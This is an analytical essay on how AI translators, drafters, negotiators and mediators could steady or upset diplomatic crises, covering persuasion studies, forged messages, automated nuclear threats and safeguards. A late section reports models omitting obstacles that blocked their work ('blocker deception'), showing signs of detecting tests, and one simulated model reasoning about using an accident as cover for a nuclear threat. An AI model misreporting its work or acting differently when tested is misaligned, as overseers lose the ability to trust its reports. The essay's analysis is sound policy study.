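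These results come from people who had nothing at stake, no colleagues to consult and no reason to distrust the other side. A diplomat expects a rival to argue for its own interests and can take a day to check its claims. None of the human persuaders were experienced negotiators, who might do better than debaters, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

But suppose B in the territory example had an AI system that could convince A that B was resolute. A would ask for 65 instead of 85, which would avoid war but leave A with less than the 73 it could otherwise expect. The system would help B get a larger share whether or not B was telling the truth.

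A could respond by ignoring everything the system wrote. That would protect A from a bluff by a soft B, but it would also prevent a resolute B from warning A, and the risk of war would return to 30%. So a one-sided advantage in persuasion can hurt the side that has it once the other side finds out.

As a less drastic defence, two governments could limit the length of messages and require a delay between them, since these limits removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. The weaker side could also use its own AI system to check the other's claims. Neither would help if the stronger side bypassed the diplomats and tried to persuade the rival's voters. The AI models' advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

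Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI models and from 7.3 to 0.4 for people. A government that agrees to a treaty because of a persuasive conversation may regret it within a year and look for a way out.

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access would not make a contest fair if the companies that supply the systems can decide which positions the systems argue for. A country that depends on a model from a rival's company would have good reason to worry about this.

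### What governments use now

Actual use is much more modest than these experiments. The table draws mainly on a report by Slunkin (2025), a former diplomat, in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, and on the Belfer Center's *AI and the Future of Conflict Resolution*, which summarises a discussion between two mediation specialists.

| Task | User | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting speeches and briefings, summarising, translating | Diplomats in many countries | In use |
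| Drafting replies to routine consular emails, which officers approve or edit | UK Foreign Office | In use |
| Presenting official statements on consular matters | Ukraine's foreign ministry | In use since 2024 |
| Consulting large groups of people online | UN missions | In use since 2020 |
| Looking for blind spots in the analysis of a conflict | Jeffrey Seul, a mediator and Harvard lecturer | In use |
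| Writing joint statements for peacebuilders | Alliance for Middle East Peace | Trial in 2024 |
| Looking for ceasefire terms in the war in Ukraine | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Experimental |
| Predicting how a rival will respond to a proposal | US State Department | Proposed |
| Detecting emotions and lies from video during talks | US negotiators | Proposed |

Drafting is the most established use. In 2023, Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, asked ChatGPT to write his talking points for a meeting. He told an audience that, compared with his department's version, they were "close enough to be scary". The State Department introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, in 2024, and staff use it to draft, translate and summarise documents. Slunkin wants the department to combine its data and AI tools in a single system.

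Officials have also used AI to prepare for real negotiations. In the clearest example from 2026, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said he used AI to word an agreement in Russia's favour. But this is only one official's description of how he works, and we don't know whether any of the AI's wording reached the other side.

The UN's work is more ambitious. According to Konya and colleagues, by early 2025 it had run more than 60 online dialogues, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. They use the same platform as the peacebuilders' dialogues, and its software estimates how participants would have voted on answers they did not see. In Libya, the UN envoy Stephanie Williams used such dialogues during ceasefire negotiations.

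Reliable information about what ordinary people would accept might give a mediator the outside knowledge that, in theory, helps in disputes about resolve. It would reveal much less about what the armed groups and governments would accept, and they decide whether to stop fighting.

The CSIS project is closer to mediation. Its researchers trained a language model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news reports about Russia's and Ukraine's positions, then used it to look for terms both governments might accept. Such a model can find overlaps in what the governments have said publicly, but it can't determine whether a demand is a real limit or a bluff.

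Slunkin's most striking examples are still hypothetical. The report opens with a naval crisis in 2028, which an AI platform called Morpheus helps to resolve before the secretary of state's plane lands. Slunkin also imagines AI copies of foreign negotiators for American diplomats to practise against, and a system that calculates that a deal would be 34% more likely if a negotiator mentioned an old treaty and offered two concessions. Nobody has shown that a model can make such a calculation reliably. There are few comparable negotiations to learn from, and their records usually leave out what each side would secretly have accepted.

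The specialists at the Belfer Center were also cautious. Seul uses language models in his work but thinks they are less suited to conflicts over sacred values or fundamentally different beliefs. Martin Wählisch, who used to lead the UN's innovation team for political affairs, said diplomacy lags behind the military in using AI. He warned that technology companies' interests could influence the tools mediators use.

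None of these accounts describes a state that has let an AI system speak for it to a rival. The closest case is Victoria Shi, the AI spokesperson for Ukraine's foreign ministry. But Shi addresses the public about consular matters, and the ministry said when it introduced Shi that people would write and check the statements.

A government might keep such an experiment secret, and there is already little difference between AI drafting a government's messages and AI speaking for it. An official under time pressure could approve an AI-drafted message to a rival after barely reading it. The rival's official might read only an AI summary of the message and approve an AI-drafted reply just as quickly. Both governments could truthfully say that a person had approved every message, even if neither official had thought carefully about any of them.

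## Would AI negotiators and translators steady or upset a crisis?

Officials who approve AI-drafted messages after a quick glance do so to save time, which governments often lack in a crisis. Diplomats once had days or weeks to assess a situation, but Slunkin notes they now have hours, sometimes only minutes. An AI intermediary could give them back some of that time, but it could also make both sides act faster and leave them with even less.

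### Where the time goes

Suppose two governments have 60 minutes before one of them must decide whether to attack. Translating a message takes 10 minutes, and the leaders who receive it deliberate for 20. One message and its reply take 2 × (10 + 20) = 60 minutes, so the governments have time for only one exchange.

| Translation | Deliberation at each end | Time for one message and reply | Full exchanges in an hour |
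|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Instant | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 22 minutes | 2 |
| Instant | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 30 |

Instant translation saves 20 minutes, which isn't enough for a second exchange. The leaders could use that time to deliberate for 30 minutes each instead of 20. The number of exchanges rises sharply only if AI systems also take over the deliberation, which is when somebody might notice a mistake.

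In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recall the best-known case of a person noticing a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and didn't pass the warning to his superiors. A machine programmed to forward every alarm would have left Soviet leaders a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. They might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows how close the incident came to causing a war.

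Automated systems can also trigger each other. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to each other's sales and wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares this "flash crash" with military escalation and argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt the AI systems on every side.

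But delay can be valuable in itself. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in trading on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop a sharp fall in prices. The exchange could impose that pause on every trader, but nobody can impose one on two rival states. They could agree in advance on a minimum delay between messages, but a government that feared a first strike would be tempted to ignore it. And if one government's system always answers within a minute, an hour's silence may look like preparation for an attack.

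Speed is more clearly useful for short factual warnings, such as one about a stray aircraft, which need little deliberation.

### A different assurance for every reader

AI could help an honest government explain itself. A small state with few linguists could use it to tell its neighbour about a military exercise in good time, in the neighbour's language, and to answer every follow-up question. A government preparing an attack could use it in the same way, and could write a different explanation for each official on the other side.

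AI-written arguments tailored to the reader seem to persuade strangers. Slunkin describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum. A second model guessed each user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts to tailor the comments to them. The comments scored higher than those of nearly all human commenters. But this is weak evidence about foreign ministers, because people use this forum to invite others to change their minds, and the users didn't know they were arguing with a machine.

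Tailoring assurances to different audiences can also backfire. If B tells A's generals that its troops are on exercise and tells A's diplomats that the troops are hunting smugglers, A will discover the contradiction as soon as the two groups compare notes. Even consistent assurances can be overlooked when there are too many of them, as Soviet public statements were during the Berlin crisis.

A government could try to predict what a rival will do instead of listening to its assurances. The Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024) describes hypothetical AI copies of foreign leaders, built from their speeches, writings and telephone calls. Accurate copies would reduce the uncertainty that leads to some wars. The article warns, however, that leaders might respond by restricting information about themselves, spreading misleading data, or acting unpredictably to make the copies less accurate.

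In the territory example, A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is resolute, and it will make the smaller demand only if that chance is at least 50%. Suppose A has a model of B's leader that is right 80% of the time. If the model classifies B as resolute, A's estimate rises to 63% and A makes the smaller demand. War then happens only when B is resolute and the model misclassifies it, so the risk of war falls from 30% to 6%.

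If a soft B learns to fool the model half the time, a prediction that B is resolute raises A's estimate to only 41%. A then makes the larger demand whatever the model predicts, so the risk of war is 30% again. A model built from a leader's public speeches would be easy to fool because those speeches are mostly cheap talk. Secretly intercepted calls would be better evidence until the leader suspected someone was listening.

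### Forged messages

In November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened him. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert. India said its minister had never made the call. That hoax didn't require AI, but in 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to at least three foreign ministers. The attempt seems to have failed, but such imitations are getting cheaper and better.

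A forgery can do harm even when it fools nobody. Suppose a leader acts on an urgent call only if she is at least 90% sure it is genuine. If two calls in 100 are fake, she acts at once, but if 20 are fake, she stops to check every call, including the 80 genuine ones. Someone could therefore disrupt a crisis channel by sending many clumsy fakes.

Forgeries also make it less risky to lie in private, because a leader whose promise turns up in a recording can now say that a machine made the recording. But a promise made on live television in front of a crowd is still hard to disown.

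Slunkin wants laws that require a visible and a digital watermark on AI-generated video and images, with penalties for leaving them off. Watermarks would help with material from ordinary companies, but a hostile intelligence service would not add them. Marking the genuine messages is more reliable. With a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to produce a code that matches only that message, and the recipient checks the code with a public key. A valid signature shows that the sender had the secret key and that nobody has altered the message.

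A signature doesn't show that a message is true. Signatures protect the channel from outsiders, but either government can still sign a bluff, so the bargaining problem remains. Signatures also do little for the public, who may see a forged video and demand a response before the two governments have spoken.

### Whose promise is it?

If an AI negotiator agrees to withdraw troops, it is safest to assume that the agreement binds nobody until an authorised official confirms it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was written for people. It lets a state make a treaty through certain officials, such as its head of government or foreign minister, or through a person with written authority. If anyone else agrees to a treaty, the agreement has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

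Companies have less room than governments to disown their AI systems. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A government that disowns its AI negotiator usually risks a reaction from its rival but not a tribunal ruling.

Non-binding offers have some advantages. Two AI negotiators could explore thousands of combinations of borders, payments and timetables overnight, and the governments could review only the most promising. Neither side would seem weak for raising an idea, because its officials would not have endorsed it.

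But such offers are cheap talk, and they may also reduce the penalty for bluffing. In the territory example, a penalty of 10 for lying left a 15% risk of war. If B's leader could avoid half of that penalty by blaming the software, the risk would rise to 22.5%. A government could limit the problem by publishing what its system may settle alone, such as when a convoy crosses a checkpoint, and requiring a minister's signature for everything else.

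Blaming the machine might also help a leader back down. A government that had issued a rash threat could say that its AI system had overstated its position, and the rival could accept this without believing it. The Hainan letter worked similarly because each government could describe it differently at home. But a state that was deliberately testing its rival's defences could use the same excuse. In Payne's simulations, one model's private reasoning included the option of using an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Each use of the excuse would also make the system's later messages, including honest ones, less believable.

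### Letting a machine carry out the threat

A government can also use a machine to make backing down harder for itself. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring destruction on the state that made it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the decision to a computer could make the threat more credible, because a computer wouldn't take the consequences into account unless somebody programmed it to. They compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

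The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that the United States needs such a system to deter nuclear attack. The argument has some force, because an enemy gains less by striking first if retaliation is certain even after the leaders are dead. But a fully automatic system would have no one like Petrov to question a false alarm.

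Schwartz and Horowitz were more interested in using automation for aggression. In their study, which first appeared in 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*, they asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. The table shows how the automated version changed people's answers.

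| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

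In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed attacking after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the ordinary one. The effect on support was weaker in the second survey, possibly because it left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision.

The members of Parliament are the closest to real decision-makers. They thought both threats equally likely to lead to nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have found backing down from an automated threat easier to justify to voters. Each member saw both versions, which makes small differences easier to detect but also helps members guess the purpose of the comparison.

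The public's fear of accidents complicates the result. NATO should have more reason to hold back if doing so would reduce the risk of a nuclear attack by more. In the first survey, automation raised the expected risk by about 12 points if NATO attacked and by about 13 points if it didn't, so by these estimates holding back would reduce the risk no more than it would without automation. People may have become more cautious because the situation seemed more frightening, or because they expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way.

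The surveys also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real Russian leader would have to prove that it was on and that he couldn't secretly turn it off, without giving NATO a chance to disable the system. The Soviet Union kept Dead Hand secret, so it could not have used the system to threaten anyone.

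The results still give some reason to worry that a government might try this. But Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, and a US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no such pledge.

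The same reasoning applies to AI negotiators on a smaller scale. A government could give its system a minimum demand and no means of lowering it, then show the other side the instructions. This could win the government a better deal against a flexible opponent. But if both governments did this, their minimums could clash like the two leaders' televised promises, and the systems would fail to agree.

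### Whose machine is it?

A government that relies on an AI system needs to know when the system has failed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

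These were not tests of diplomacy, and extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the omissions. But a similar failure could be serious in a crisis. Suppose a system can't open the map attached to a rival's proposal and summarises the text without mentioning the map. The minister would then approve a ceasefire line without knowing that nobody had looked at the map. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested, so testing may not reveal how often such omissions happen.

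A rival can also influence an AI system from outside, by spreading false claims that the system then repeats. Slunkin cites a 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network 33% of the time. The test asked about claims the network had spread, so the figure would be much lower for ordinary questions. But a foreign ministry would ask about the subjects on which a rival has most reason to plant false stories.

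The supplier of an AI negotiator or translator may be a greater danger than the model. For decades, governments around the world bought cipher machines from a Swiss company, Crypto AG. In 2020, journalists revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged many of its machines. The United States reportedly read President Sadat's messages to Cairo in 1978, while it was mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David. Those talks succeeded, so a mediator that spies on one side doesn't necessarily ruin a deal, but Egypt might not have come if it had known.

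An AI supplier could learn more than Crypto AG's owners did, because officials would ask its system for advice as well as sending messages through it. Their questions might reveal the worst terms they would accept. Even a supplier that couldn't read the questions might notice a defence ministry suddenly translating hundreds of pages of Korean at three in the morning.

If both rivals use the same supplier, it could know both sides' limits. In the territory example, it would know that A would settle for 45 and B for 35, so a deal was possible. In theory it could act as a confidential mediator, but neither government would have agreed to this, and the supplier would not be following any rules known to them. If it told B about A's minimum, A could lose up to 20 points of territory. That leak would be unfair to A but need not cause a war, whereas a leak about the weakness of A's army could invite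 an attack.

Sharing a supplier also makes mistakes harder to catch. One way to check a translation is to have another system translate it back. If two independent systems each miss one serious error in 100, together they miss only one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model may misunderstand the same phrase in the same way, and the second copy would then add almost no protection. The supplier, or the government of its home country, could also cut off one side's service during a crisis.

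A government can keep its questions private by running a model on its own computers. It would still have to trust whoever trained the model, and it might have to use a weaker one, because companies don't release all of their best models. Slunkin proposes a single system for the US State Department, with a board that would check every major update for bias, leaks and vulnerability to planted commands. Smaller foreign ministries, which would gain most from cheap translation, may not be able to afford a system like this.

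### Could AI help check that a deal holds?

Better translation or drafting won't solve a commitment problem. AI might do more by helping each side check whether the other is keeping its word.

In the example of the rising state, A would accept a limit on B's army if it could trust B to comply. Suppose B needs 12 months to build enough forces to tip the balance. If A takes 15 months to discover a breach, it is too late, but if it takes three, A has nine months to respond while it is still strong enough. B can foresee this, so faster detection leaves it with less to gain by cheating, even though no machine can punish B.

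AI systems could shorten the delay by searching satellite images and sensor records for signs of a breach. Suppose inspectors receive 10,000 images a month, of which 10 show a violation. A system that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent images would flag 9 violations and about 100 innocent images. The inspectors would have to study about 109 images instead of 10,000. But more than nine in ten alarms would be false, so this use of AI makes sense only if people check the alarms before any are passed to the other government as accusations.

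Inspection is also difficult because states have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A state may be willing to prove that it has only 100 missiles but not to show its rival where they are. For nuclear warhead inspections, engineers designed instruments that measure a warhead and show only a green or red light. An AI inspector could apply the same idea to more complicated questions. It could, for example, read a military base's records and report only whether the number of vehicles was within the limit.

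Both sides would have to trust such an inspector. The state under inspection would worry that the inspector secretly recorded more than it should, and the other state would worry that its rival had learned to fool the inspector. They could build it together and examine every part, but a large AI model is much harder to examine than an instrument with two lights. AI may also be one of the hardest things to inspect. A satellite can show that a rival has built a data centre, but not which model is running inside.

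### Which jobs help with which causes

The table matches the four jobs with the four causes of missed deals. Most of its entries rest on theory and on evidence from related settings, since nobody has compared these uses of AI in real crises.

| | Accident or misreading | Fear of being struck first | Private information | Commitment problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translator** | Most useful here, but a fluent error can cause a new misreading | Useful if neither side wants to attack | Little effect, since a bluff is as easy to translate as the truth | Makes the terms clearer but no firmer |
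| **Drafter or adviser** | Can suggest innocent explanations, but may leave out what it couldn't check | Can calm or alarm, depending on the model and its instructions | Helps its own side understand the rival, and also helps it bluff | Can help design limits and inspections |
| **Negotiator** | Can agree on simple practical steps quickly | Dangerous if it acts faster than officials can check | Informative only if its offers bind the government | Can find better trades but can't enforce them |
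| **Mediator** | Can pass on a correction if both sides trust it | Can propose that both sides pull back at the same time | May reduce lying about strength, if it keeps secrets and can quit | Can help monitor a deal, but somebody else must guarantee it |

### Safeguards

The most common proposal is to require a person to approve whatever an AI system sends or recommends. American policy on autonomous weapons already includes a similar rule. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, as saying that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force." But approval can become a formality, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that people tend to trust computers too much. A ministry could require the approving official to write down, without the system's help, the request in the message and how the rival might misread it.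 This would take a few minutes, so instant translation would save less time.

Both governments should also keep the original of every message with its translation, so that the recipient's linguists can check the translation, as they can on the Moscow–Washington hotline. The governments should agree beforehand that the original prevails if the two differ, because otherwise each side may rely on whichever version suits it.

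Authenticated channels would protect against forgeries if both governments exchange keys before a crisis and practise replacing a stolen one. The governments could also agree on what to do when an AI-controlled ship or aircraft behaves strangely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give militaries a regular forum for sharing information about the AI systems they deploy, so their officers would already know each other when an accident happened.

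Finally, the two governments need a line that works without AI, in case the system fails, the supplier withdraws it or either side stops trusting it. The equipment would be cheap, but the governments would also need interpreters who know the vocabulary of missiles and ceasefires. Slunkin expects AI to replace many foreign ministry translators within a few years. A ministry that lets its interpreters go might have nobody who could interpret on the line.
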